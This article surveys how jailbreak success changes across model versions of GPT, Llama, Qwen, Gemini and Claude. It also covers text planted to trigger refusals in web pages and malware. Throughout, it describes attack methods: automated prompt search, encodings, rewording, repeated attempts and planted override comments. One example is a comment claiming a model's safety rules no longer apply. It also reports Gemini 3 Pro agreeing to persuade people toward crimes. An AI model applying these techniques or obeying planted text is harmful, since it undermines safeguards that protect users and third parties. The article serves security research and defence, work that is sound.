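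The community prompts worked poorly on Llama 2 and not at all on its successors. The success rates of PAIR and TAP barely changed. LAA starts from a written template and searches for an ending that makes it work. Its success rate did not fall in the first upgrade but fell by a third in the second.

Meanwhile, the Zulu attack and the combined Base64 attack became more successful with each version. Chu and colleagues argue that models able to read more languages and codes can be attacked in more ways, and that this is why such attacks did well on GPT-4. This probably explains the rise on Llama too, though nobody tested how well the three models understand Zulu. Even when the Zulu attack worked 21% of the time, a forbidden question was less likely to get an answer in Zulu than in English, because the list of questions again included subjects, such as political campaigning, that the models discuss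 freely.

On Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the attacks succeeded less often on average (29% and 26%) than plain questions did (39%). In a related test, the Llama models also answered attacks that Chu and colleagues had generated against another model, Vicuna, less often than plain questions. Chu and colleagues suggest that Llama may detect the unusual features of a jailbreak as well as the harmful request. That would be the same side effect as on the November snapshot of GPT-3.5, although some of the attacks may also have garbled the questions.

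### Better refusals and worse answers

Liu and colleagues compared how often each version rejects jailbreaks, how well it classifies text altered to mislead it, and whether it can tell a correct answer from a made-up one. They generated the jailbreaks with PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz and used GPT-4 as the judge. They report rejections rather than successful jailbreaks, so higher scores are better.

Of the three GPT-3.5 snapshots tested, the one from November 2023 had the highest rejection rates, both for forbidden questions asked plainly and for jailbreak attempts. The January 2024 snapshot that replaced it had lower rejection rates, which shows that a developer's later version can lose some of the resistance an earlier one had gained.

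GPT-4's resistance to jailbreaks also rose and fell between versions. The January 2024 version resisted all three attacks best, but the next one, from April, was the weakest of the four against GPTFuzz. The June 2023 version was the weakest against PAIR and TAP, and it rejected only 54% of the forbidden questions even without an attack. The plain name gpt-4 pointed to this version, so programmers who did not choose a specific version got one of the least protected. Among three versions of GPT-4o, the last, from November 2024, generally resisted jailbreaks best.

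A model can also get better at refusing plain requests while getting worse at resisting jailbreaks. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rejected more plain forbidden questions but fewer jailbreaks than its two predecessors. A tester who sent only direct requests would have judged it the safest of the three.

Liu and colleagues also calculate how much of a model's performance an attack removes. If *C* is the rejection rate for plain forbidden questions and *R* the rate under attack, the drop is

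(*C* − *R*) / *C*

The percentage drop in rejection rate from plain questions to jailbreaks can be misleading, because a model with a larger drop may still reject more jailbreaks. Suppose an old model rejects 40% of plain questions and 36% of jailbreaks, while its successor rejects 90% and 60%. The drop is 10% for the old model and 33% for the new one. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in the smaller Qwen models, where the upgraded versions had both the largest drops and the best rejection rates.

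The November snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best of the three but did worst at classification. When Liu and colleagues asked it whether unaltered sentences were positive or negative, it was right 18.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the other two snapshots. In a second test, the models had to choose between a correct answer and a false one that another model had written. The November snapshot did worst on dialogue and general questions. The June snapshot did best on both but worst on summaries.

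The model scored 18.9% on a choice between two labels, where guessing would give about 50%. It can hardly have been that bad at recognising a positive sentence. Liu and colleagues examined its outputs and found that it often did not use the required answer format, so much of the apparent loss of accuracy was a failure to follow instructions.

They suggest that new safety systems in the November version may have harmed its performance on other tasks, but the evidence is thin. They cite an OpenAI announcement about keeping "GPTs" within the company's usage policies. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT, and the announcement may have had nothing to do with how OpenAI trained the November version.

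In an experiment more directly relevant to the trade-off, they then trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 examples from a dataset designed to make models safer.

| Measure | Before safety training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected plain forbidden questions | 31% | 81% |
| Rejected GPTFuzz jailbreaks | 14% | 44% |
| Rejected PAIR jailbreaks | 17% | 86% |
| Rejected TAP jailbreaks | 16% | 91% |
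| Classified sentiment correctly | 84% | 52% |
| Recognised duplicate questions | 52% | 38% |

The training made the model much harder to jailbreak, even though it wasn't aimed at these three attacks in particular, but it also made the model considerably less accurate on ordinary tasks. On three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell on one and rose on the other two, from almost nothing to about 17%. However, training on 20,000 examples of anything might have disturbed the model's tendency to reply with a single label. Without a comparison run on the same amount of harmless data, the experiment can't separate the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of further training in general.

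Programmers who notice such side effects may have a reason to stay on an older snapshot, which would also keep the older refusals in place. Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying a model retest it before switching versions.

### Larger models and complicated attacks

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, which included more recent models, in *JailMeter*. They wrote 60 malicious questions in six categories and applied 11 published jailbreak methods to each, including community prompts, PAIR and the past-tense rewording. They sent the resulting 660 attacks to 12 models, eight from OpenAI's GPT series and four from Meta's Llama series. A small model they had trained as a judge counted an attack as successful only if the response fully answered the original question.

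Jailbreaks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was clearest within a single family of models. Huang and colleagues read this as a sign that safety training has improved.

Newer models may well be safer, but the study's method favours them. Whenever an attack needed a model to build it, the researchers used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, then sent the finished text to all 12 models. Some of these methods adjust a prompt until it works on one model. Like an optimised string, that prompt may fail on a later model because it was fitted to a different one, even if the later model is no safer. The result is good evidence that old attacks work less well on new models, but weaker evidence of how those models would handle attacks built against them.

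Huang and colleagues also found that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones. The smaller models often failed to follow the attack's instructions and produced something incoherent or off-topic. For example, one of the 11 methods scrambles the forbidden request, supplies program code that unscrambles it, and asks the model to complete a second program that solves the "problem". A model has to be fairly good at programming to produce the harmful answer. Larger models can do this, so attacks that get past their refusals succeed more often.

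Chu and colleagues also found that encoding questions in Base64 worked for 14% of them on GPT-3.5 and 49% on GPT-4. Adding instructions about how to begin and style the answer raised these figures to 31% and 74%. Liu and colleagues found that larger Llama models tended to reject fewer jailbreaks than smaller ones of the same generation, particularly in the second and third generations.

An upgrade often brings both better safety training and greater ability, which have opposite effects on complicated jailbreaks. Safety training makes the model more likely to refuse them, while greater ability makes it better at following them. A simple community prompt needs little skill from the model, so greater ability does not make it more effective, and safety training can stop it from working. If a company moves its users to a smaller, cheaper model, complicated jailbreaks may stop working because the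 model is less able to follow them, even though the developer has not improved its refusals.

### A version that refused less

Updates can also make a model comply with requests that its predecessor mostly refused. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found an example while testing whether models will try to talk people into harmful acts. In August 2025 it tested 12 models from five companies. The leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a serious crime, but many agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. Even the most cautious of four leading models tried to persuade in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

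The change of wording worked much like the past-tense attack, although nobody had designed it as a jailbreak.

FAR.AI repeated the test on newer models six months later. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 now almost never attempted persuasion on the clearly harmful topics, such as violence and human trafficking. The two models also refused in 15–20% of cases on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control of AI, where earlier models had almost never refused.

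By contrast, Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all the clearly harmful requests, up from 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 12 models in the first round, only two older and smaller ones had been more compliant. Kowal and colleagues say that Google, in its own safety report, also found Gemini 3 Pro more likely to manipulate.

The standard prompt told the model it was taking part in a research study and should persuade as if its life depended on it. This pretext could itself weaken refusals. When Kowal and colleagues removed both sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still complied with 75% of the clearly harmful requests, so the pretext accounts for only a small part of the result.

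The setting that controls how long the model reasons made a much larger difference. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion in about 90% of clearly harmful cases on the low setting and about 25% on the high one, which is lower than the 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whether the newer model was worse therefore depends partly on the setting used, and a fair comparison would need to match the settings of both versions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both settings.

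Kowal and colleagues also tested the intermediate releases of Gemini Pro, beginning with a preview of 2.5 Pro from March 2025. The rate of harmful persuasion rose and fell sharply between releases, with no overall trend. Google had by then withdrawn some of these versions, so nobody outside the company can repeat those tests. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash was more cautious than Gemini 3 Pro, although in previous generations the Flash models had been less cautious than the Pro models.

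These figures do not describe the newer models that all three companies have since released. The Gemini results are still the clearest evidence here that a refusal can disappear in an update, so anyone who relies on one has to check it on every release.

### Why the rates cannot be combined

The research groups agree that well-known jailbreaks tend to become less effective over time, and that this happens in jumps, but they disagree about whether newer versions are safer overall. Huang and colleagues found a general improvement, Liu and colleagues found no consistent improvement, and Kowal and colleagues found that the result depended on the company. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what each group sent to the models and what it counted.

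| Study | Versions compared | What the researchers sent | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Three GPT-3.5 snapshots | Community prompts, word for word, five times per question | Attempts that got an answer |
| Chu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks; three Llama models | Community prompts, disguised questions and searched-for prompts | Attacks that got some of the requested content |
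| Liu and colleagues | GPT, Llama and Qwen versions | Prompts from three automated methods | Rejections |
| Huang and colleagues | Eight GPT and four Llama models | 660 ready-made attacks | Complete answers to the original question |
| Kowal and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Gemini versions | Requests to persuade, with no jailbreak | Attempts at persuasion |

The difference between an old model's rate in one row and a new model's rate in another is not reliable evidence of progress, because the studies may have judged success differently. Huang and colleagues collected 330 responses to jailbreaks, leaving out those with obvious refusal phrases, and had people label each one. They then ran the judging methods of earlier studies on the same responses. Their published figures imply that the annotators counted 73 successes (22%). The method of Chu and colleagues labelled about 305 (92%) as successes,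 because it accepts responses that are merely related to the question. The method of Shen and colleagues identified none of the 73.

The gap would be smaller in a full test, since the judges would agree about most plain refusals. Huang and colleagues also ran both methods with GPT-4o-mini, which may judge differently from the models the original studies used. But changing the judge could still produce a larger apparent improvement than most updates do.

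Using the same questions and judge instructions doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues took both from Chu and colleagues, and the two groups have members in common. Both tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on forbidden questions without any attack. Chu and colleagues found that it answered 31% of them, while Liu and colleagues found that it rejected nearly all. Chu and colleagues used the model's most likely response, whereas Liu and colleagues sampled responses with some randomness and cut them off after 512 tokens. It is not obvious why this would make such a large difference.

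Part of the answer may be what counted as a rejection. Liu and colleagues also tested raw Llama models, which Meta had not trained to act as assistants or to refuse anything, and these "rejected" nearly every forbidden question too. A raw model often continues a question with more text instead of answering it, and the judge seems to have counted these useless replies as rejections. A low success rate can therefore mean either that a model refused or that it failed to produce anything useful.

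## Text planted to make a model refuse

By November 2023, old jailbreak prompts had accidentally become refusal triggers on GPT-3.5, but some people make refusal triggers on purpose. They put text in a web page, document or program where a model will probably read it, hoping the model will refuse and abandon its task. Site owners have done this to keep Claude away from their pages, and malware authors have tried it to stop AI tools from examining their code.

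The person who plants the text doesn't choose the model that reads it, write the model's instructions or decide what the software does after a refusal. A change to any of these can disable the trigger.

### Anthropic's test string

Starting with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's classifiers could cut off a reply while Claude was still writing it. The programmer's software then received part of an answer and no message to show the user. By September 2025, Anthropic's documentation included a test string that produced a refusal on demand. Programmers could use it to check how their software handled a refusal without writing a prompt harmful enough to reliably set off a classifier.

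The string contained nothing harmful, so the refusal didn't depend on any judgement about its content. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik contrasts it with ordinary alarming words, which can also cause refusals but are less predictable because their effect depends on the developer's policy and the surrounding text.

Frichette lists ways someone other than the programmer could get the string to Claude, including through web forms, retrieved documents, error logs and shared chats. Users could also put it in their own sessions to escape an automated compliance check. Olejnik gives the example of a program that asks Claude to assess a design document. If the document's footer contained the string, the run could end before any checks happened, and the record could look like a normal completion.

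Some site owners used the string to protect themselves. The blogger Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of AI-generated spam, added it to every page of a blog. When Aphyr then asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. Even then, in Aphyr's tests, the string had no effect in ordinary paragraphs and stopped Claude only when the page marked it as computer code. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so a newly added string could take days to work.

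Once the string appeared in a conversation, Claude kept refusing. Applications usually resend the whole conversation to the model with each new message, so every later request also contained the string. Anthropic told programmers in its documentation to remove or change the refused turn before continuing, and warned that the refusals would otherwise continue.

clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, describes how confusing this could be. The post is signed by an AI agent built on Claude, which ran on a schedule and regularly fetched its own Wikipedia talk page. Someone had put the string there, with a comment about testing a "killswitch". The agent's sessions began to die without an error message, and the logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong. Removing its Wikipedia task didn't help, probably because the stored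 conversation already contained the string. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The eventual repair replaced the string before it could reach the model and cleared the stored conversation.

A commenter on Aphyr's blog had predicted that Anthropic would remove the string from its documentation and stop it from working in material that Claude reads. Frichette notes on the security site Hacking the Cloud that the string had stopped working by May 2026. By the middle of that month, Anthropic's documentation page *Streaming refusals* no longer included the string and offered no replacement.

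Site owners who relied on the string therefore lost their protection without spammers or agent operators having to find a way around it. Anthropic had published the string for programmers to use in testing, and it had good reason to disable it, since anyone could use the string to interrupt a customer's work. Programmers who used it for testing lost their test too.

### Weapons text in malware

Attackers can also plant text that a model would refuse if a user typed it. On 8 June 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions of six Python packages for biological research to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. The packages stole passwords and access keys in a campaign that became known as Hades. According to SC Media, the security company Socket counted 23 affected package versions in all.

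*Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) describes one file that opened with 99 lines of planted comments, which a computer skips when it runs the program. The malicious code began on line 101. The comments were written to look like a classified briefing and included a statement that the model's safety rules no longer applied, along with a request for instructions for biological and nuclear weapons.

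The comment is written as a jailbreak, but the attackers presumably wanted it to fail, since they had no use for an answer about weapons. A jailbreak that no longer works may be more likely to trigger a refusal than a plain question, because a developer may have trained the model to refuse the text around the request as well as the request itself.

*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's explanation that the comment could cause refusals, confusion or a premature verdict in "weak pipelines", meaning tools that give a model the start of a file without marking it as untrusted. Conventional detection methods, such as searching for known patterns and watching what a program does, still worked. Raj's employer, Endor Labs, had the six packages quarantined within 30 minutes of publication, so the comment didn't hide them from Endor Labs. The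 quarantine doesn't show how a language model would have responded to the file.

At the end of August 2026, the security company ESET described a simpler version, which it named GuardBreaker. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used a malicious script against a target in Ukraine. One comment in the script was a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The script downloaded MATCHBOIL, a program the group uses to install further malware. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), UAC-0099 has previously passed compromised targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

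ESET infers that UAC-0099 expected its target to use an AI scanner. This is plausible, because the group had checked victims' computers for established analysis programs in other recent attacks. But attackers can add a comment in seconds, so its presence is weak evidence that they had tested it or knew which model would read it.

ESET describes GuardBreaker as an attempt and doesn't name any tool that it stopped. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) says public reports had not identified any model or security product that the technique had defeated. A social media post described one refusal by Claude Fable 5 but didn't include a benchmark. A single refusal of a malware file is hard to interpret because Fable 5 also has cybersecurity classifiers and might have blocked the file for its code rather than for the comment. To find out, a tester would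 have to send the same file several times with the comment and several times without it.

Other planted text is meant to make a model follow the attacker's instructions. ESET mentions a prompt in the wider campaign around Hades that told the model to report the package as clean. *In the Wild* (2025), Check Point Research's account of an earlier malware sample, describes an instruction to disregard previous orders and shows that it failed against some models. A refusal trigger requires less, because the model only has to react to the planted request as it would to a user's. Even then, the attacker benefits only if the scanner lets a file through after a refusal.

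### What made Claude Opus 4.6 refuse

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on a recent model. It is mainly about misleading variable names in JavaScript, but it also tests whether planted material makes Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to analyse a program, in this case a harmless physics simulation that draws a network of connected points.

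In the exploratory part, Guzmán Lorenzo added inert text to the code, including false comments, legal threats and text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The model dismissed this text as dead code or attempted prompt injection in all 7 tests and continued the analysis, which counts against GuardBreaker's approach.

It is a small result, though. Each condition had a single run, and the tests covered different kinds of text. According to the study's index, only two of the readable files contained weapons text, one on its own and one in combination with everything else. Even if all seven tests had used the same text, a trigger that worked up to about 35% of the time would still have had at least a 5% chance of failing seven times in a row, because

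(1 − 0.35)^7 ≈ 0.05

With two tests, the same calculation allows a success rate as high as 78%.

Functions that looked like real malware had a stronger effect. Guzmán Lorenzo added readable functions that built stolen-credential records, ransom notes and lists of security holes. In repeated tests through the API, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each refused in 3 out of 3 runs. Alarming names alone didn't cause a refusal. When a function named for credential theft only calculated the distance between two points, the model identified it as physics code with an odd name.

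Making malware-like functions harder to read could remove the refusal. When an obfuscation tool had scrambled the file, Opus 4.6 treated the task as a forensic investigation and unscrambled the malicious functions too. In another test, with more realistic malware and only partial scrambling, it classified the whole file as malware and stopped reading. These were also single runs, so they show that both responses can happen but give little evidence of how often.

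The user's prompt also mattered. Opus 4.6 never refused in five runs on a scrambled file with misleading names and no malware, but the study recorded refusals in all five runs with a prompt that presented the task as security work. The counting method may have contributed to this, because a program searched the replies for words and phrases such as "malware", "compromised" and "I won't", and a helpful security report could easily contain the first two. Guzmán Lorenzo checked ten replies by hand, including some from the security prompt, and agreed with the program each time, though ten is a small sample.

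Whether a model refuses a file can depend on the setting, and a malware author can't know which setting a scanner uses. Through the API, Opus 4.6 refused a file that combined malware-like functions with misleading names in 5 out of 5 runs. It did not refuse the same file in the single exploratory run in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The model had the same name both times, but Claude Code adds its own instructions and lets the model open files and run commands.

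Guzmán Lorenzo designed the files, ran the tests and scored the results alone, and runs a website whose protected code is one of the study's examples. Guzmán Lorenzo acknowledges these limits and leaves retesting after model updates to future work.

The two reports are too little evidence to conclude that planted text stops newer Claude models more easily, even though Fable 5 refused and the older Opus 4.6 dismissed the text. Each report rests on very few runs, and nobody is known to have given both models the same file under the same instructions. Fable 5 also has unusually strict classifiers, so a filter might have caused its refusal even if the underlying model would have dismissed the text too.

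### Code designed to be refused

Some researchers plant refusal triggers to protect legitimate code. *Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces eight ways to alter a program, without changing what it does, to try to stop language models from reverse-engineering a company's software. Several are meant to provoke a refusal, such as adding warnings that the code is dangerous, naming variables after weapons, or inserting insecure code where it never runs.

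Their system, Acoda, applies these changes to a program, asks three small models to unscramble the result, and scores how badly they fail. It keeps the most successful versions, adds further changes and tries again. The final versions each combine three changes. In tests on 100 short Python programs, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B refused 70% of the time and CodeLlama 7B refused 84% of the time, compared with 26% and 21% when Rao and colleagues chose the changes at random. The third model, CodeGemma 7B, never refused. Rao and colleagues suspect that its safety training was too weak for the planted text to trigger refusals.

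"Refusal" covers more than safety refusals here. An older OpenAI model sorted the replies, and it also counted a reply saying the code was too difficult to unscramble as a refusal. All the final versions included a warning comment, and the example in the paper also includes an instruction to stop and return a fixed sentence. A model that followed this instruction would probably be counted as refusing, even if its safety training had played no part. The 70% and 84% figures therefore combine safety refusals, obedience to planted instructions, and ordinary failure.

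Rao and colleagues then tried the altered programs on newer models without refitting them. They conclude that Acoda's effectiveness "does not diminish with model upgrades". But their success measure counts both refusals and failed attempts to unscramble the code. They also report how many replies contained code, which puts an upper limit on refusals and suggests a different conclusion.

| Model used to create the altered programs | Refusals | Newer related model | Refusals, at most |
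|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 70% | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 31% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 84% | Llama 3.3 70B | 17% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0% | Gemma 3 12B | 56% |

The refusal rate fell by more than half in the DeepSeek and Llama families. It probably rose a lot in the Gemma family, since Rao and colleagues say that Gemma 3 refused often. The same planted text can therefore become less effective on one company's newer model and more effective on another's.

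The falls have more than one possible cause. Acoda had fitted the changes to the older models, and a fitted trigger tends to work less well on other models. The newer models are also larger, and Llama 3.3 is a general model while CodeLlama specialises in programming. Rao and colleagues suggest that larger models more often recognise the planted material as irrelevant. In one case they show, a version of DeepSeek-R1 removed a fake security hole from the code. They also warn that Acoda may stop working if developers change how they train models for safety, or if someone cleans the code before a model reads it.

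### Separating data from instructions

ESET attributes GuardBreaker to a basic weakness of language models, which receive trusted instructions and untrusted material as one stream of text with no reliable boundary between them. For example, a scanner's instruction to look for malware reaches the model in the same stream as a comment inside the malware.

Developers can train a model to give less authority to text in files and web pages. A model that has learned this well no longer mistakes the weapons request for the user's own, and it can report the comment as a sign of malicious intent, since such a request serves no purpose in normal software. The same training should weaken planted commands to report a file as clean. An update meant to stop prompt injection can therefore disable refusal triggers even if the developer never considered them.

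A safeguard classifier may not distinguish a weapons request that a user typed from one that a scanner found in a file. If it looks for dangerous subject matter anywhere in the input, it may block both. Making the classifier stricter can then bring back a trigger that had stopped working on the model itself.

Suppose the classifier blocks a file with probability *c*, and the model refuses with probability *m* if the file gets through. The overall chance of a refusal is

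*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*

In an invented example, a scanner's classifier blocks 2% of files with a planted comment, and its model refuses half of the rest, so the comment works 51% of the time. An update that teaches the model to separate data from instructions might lower the model's refusal rate to 5%, and the comment would then work only 7% of the time. If the developer later installs a classifier that blocks 60% of such files, the comment would work 62% of the time, even though the model is as good as before at ignoring it.

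Noqta, a technology site, reports that Fable 5's early filters flagged the single word "Hello" from one researcher and the word "cancer" from an immunologist. The report is secondhand and the filters have changed since, but a filter strict enough to flag a greeting could well flag a comment about nuclear weapons.

Anthropic now includes a policy category with its classifiers' refusals. If a malware file triggers a refusal in the "cyber" category, the malicious code is more likely to have caused it than the weapons text planted in the file.

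A block also no longer has to end the task. Anthropic now advises programmers to retry refused requests on another Claude model. Spokes Wiki's *Claude API*, an unofficial summary of the documentation, gives a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 as the usual example. A planted comment would then have to stop both models to prevent the analysis. If it stopped Fable 5 every time but Opus 4.8 then analysed the file, it would only cause a short delay.

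### Text meant to stop hostile agents

Defenders have tried planting text against AI agents, programs in which a language model browses websites and takes actions by itself. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) presents Mantis, a system that targets agents that break into computers. It sets up decoys, such as a fake file server that looks easy to attack, and hides instructions in their responses that misdirect the agent or turn the attack back on the agent's operator. This relies on the agent following instructions from an untrusted source, so it should become less effective as models get better at separating data from instructions.

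*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) comes closer to a defensive refusal trigger. It introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark for text that a website could display to stop a harmful agent. The agents' tasks include collecting personal information, writing socially divisive content and scanning a site for security holes. One kind of planted text imitates a control message from the system that runs the agent. Another is a string found by computer search, using a reversed version of the jailbreak-string method.

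The search used Llama-3.1-8B, and the benchmark applies the resulting string to other models without adapting it. The string therefore has the same weakness as the optimised jailbreaks that Meade and colleagues tested, which didn't work consistently on models other than the ones used to produce them. If an agent's operator switched to a new model for unrelated reasons, the string could stop working.

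KILLBENCH also includes a plain-language legal notice, with no hidden commands, that restricts the site to human visitors and cites real computer-misuse laws. The hypothesis is that a safety-trained model will recognise the restriction and obey it. Legal threats did not make Opus 4.6 refuse in Guzmán Lorenzo's exploratory test, but that model was analysing harmless code at a user's request, so it had less reason to refuse than an agent collecting people's personal data.

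A notice like this might keep working after updates better than a fake control message would. A model that separates data from instructions well should ignore a command on a web page, but it can still use the page as evidence about whether its task is acceptable. If the notice makes it clearer that the site's owner has forbidden the task, a more careful model could be more likely to stop. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have published a retest of KILLBENCH's texts on newer versions of the models. The notice would also work only on a model with safety training, and an attacker who knows about the notice can use a model without that training or remove the notice before the model reads the page.

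## Why a dead prompt does not mean a secure model

Saved jailbreak prompts tend to work less well on newer models, but attackers can create new ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, yet researchers keep finding new ones. Attackers create prompts with methods such as wrapping requests in a certain kind of story or having a program try many rewordings. An update that blocks one prompt may leave the method behind it working as well as before.

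### Old prompts and fresh ones

In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) compared old and fresh jailbreak prompts on the March, June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5. The old prompts were a fixed attack set, a list kept word for word the same across model versions. Takemoto paired each of Shen and colleagues' 390 forbidden questions with 24 of the community prompts they had collected. The fresh prompts came from an adaptive attack, which an attacker rebuilds or searches for again for each model tested. Takemoto's program had the target model reword a forbidden question in milder language, sent the new wording back as a request, and tried again if the reply didn't answer the question.

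At least one of the 24 old prompts worked for 77.2% of the questions on the March snapshot of GPT-3.5, 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The new rewordings from Takemoto's program, with up to 25 tries per question, worked for more than 80% on all three snapshots. OpenAI had made GPT-3.5 better at resisting the prompts in circulation, with no visible effect on the success rate of Takemoto's rewordings.

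Many of the 390 questions are fairly innocent, and asking each one 25 times without a jailbreak got answers to 34.4% of them on the November snapshot. The difference between the old prompts and the fresh rewordings is clearer for the 30 questions about illegal activity. Repetition alone got answers to none of these, the old prompts worked for 10%, and the fresh rewordings worked for 60%. For health advice, the old prompts did better than the rewordings (93% against 53%), probably because milder language helps little when the question wasn't disturbing to begin with.

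The old prompts' decline appears less steep in Takemoto's tests than in those by Shen and colleagues. This is partly because Takemoto counted a question as broken if any of its 24 prompts worked, so 23 could stop working without changing the result.

The method also worked best when Takemoto had the model under attack write the rewordings. GPT-3.5's own rewordings worked for 81% of the questions on the November snapshot, compared with 65% for rewordings by Google's Gemini Pro. This suggests that an attacker gains something by rerunning the method after an upgrade instead of reusing the old prompts.

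### Defences that had faced only old attacks

The same problem affects tests of defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They argue that those figures came from weak tests. The defences' designers had typically reused known attack prompts or run a standard search program without adapting it to the defence.

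Nasr and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each defence. Their programs generated prompts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the promising ones to produce the next batch. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Type of defence | Known attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions around untrusted text (two defences) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
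| Training on examples of attacks (Meta SecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
| Separate filters (four tested) | Not compared here | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |

More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. On a subset of the tests, they succeeded as a group in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

The tests favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues gave them a lot of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. In the filter tests, the program had access to the filter's confidence score, which chatbot users normally can't see. Most of the defences were also research proposals tested one at a time, so the percentages don't apply to a commercial model with several layers of protection. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

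Blocking a fixed set of attacks can be poor evidence that a model is secure. Nasr and colleagues found that defences that blocked nearly all the attacks in public tests were often among the easiest to break with new ones. An update that makes a model resist last year's jailbreaks may leave it with the same weakness.

### Repeating an attempt

Some prompts that seem dead still work if an attacker repeats them often enough. Suppose an update cuts a trigger's success rate from 20% of attempts to 2%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is still

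1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 20% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% |
| 35 | Over 99% | 51% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 87% |
| 150 | Over 99% | 95% |

After the update, the attacker needs 50 attempts on average instead of 5. That will put off many people who type their prompts by hand, but a program can send 50 requests in minutes. The attacker must still work out which reply is the useful one, which is hard for a person who doesn't know the subject.

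Real attempts are often not independent, which usually hurts the attacker. If all the successes come from a tenth of the requests, 100 attempts at each request can succeed on at most 10% of them. Resending text that a filter has already blocked usually fails again. Developers can also respond to failed attempts. If a company closes an account after ten attempts, the attacker has had an 18% chance of success and needs a new account to continue.

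An attacker who learns from failures has better odds than the formula gives. Takemoto's program and those of Nasr and colleagues used earlier attempts to choose later ones, so the chance of success could rise as they went along. The 87% therefore illustrates how much repetition can matter, but a real attacker's chance could be well above or below it.

Retrying a jailbreak that rarely works is also a poor way to get help with a long project. Someone who needs 20 separate answers would have to send about 1,000 requests on average if 2% succeed, but only about 27 if 75% do. Researchers who study the most serious misuse therefore look for *universal jailbreaks*, which work reliably across many harmful requests to the same model.

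### From ten minutes to seven hours

Searches for universal jailbreaks provide the best evidence that some models have become harder to break. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attack models from most of the leading companies. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compared how long they took to find a universal jailbreak for each of two models released six months apart. The older model took about 10 minutes because a public attack the team already knew still worked on it. The newer one took over seven hours, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the team had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks performed about equally well.

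That is roughly a 40-fold increase in expert effort. The defences may have improved by more than that, because Davies says the team's methods grew more sophisticated whenever defences improved. A novice would presumably have needed far longer than seven hours.

But the comparison covers only two unnamed systems, which may come from different companies. It also covers only biological misuse, one of the areas that developers protect most heavily. In another example from Davies, a single model took about five hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about half an hour and others about five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on the attacker.

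The team also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The familiar public attacks had presumably stopped working on the second model, but experts with a working day to spend on it still jailbroke it.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, which also ran the persuasion tests on Gemini, measures resistance to jailbreaks in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four companies in June and July 2026, using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

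Timm and colleagues built the attacks from 67 components, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encodings. They took most of the components from public sources but usually wrote their own versions, because they expected companies to have patched the exact prompts that were widely shared. Like Takemoto, they assumed that the idea behind a prompt would still work after its original wording stopped working.

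A program combined the components at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. Testing began with eight requests per domain. An attack that succeeded on at least half of those in a domain moved on to 24 different ones, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, to all 72. This avoided running attacks that were unlikely to succeed on every request.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
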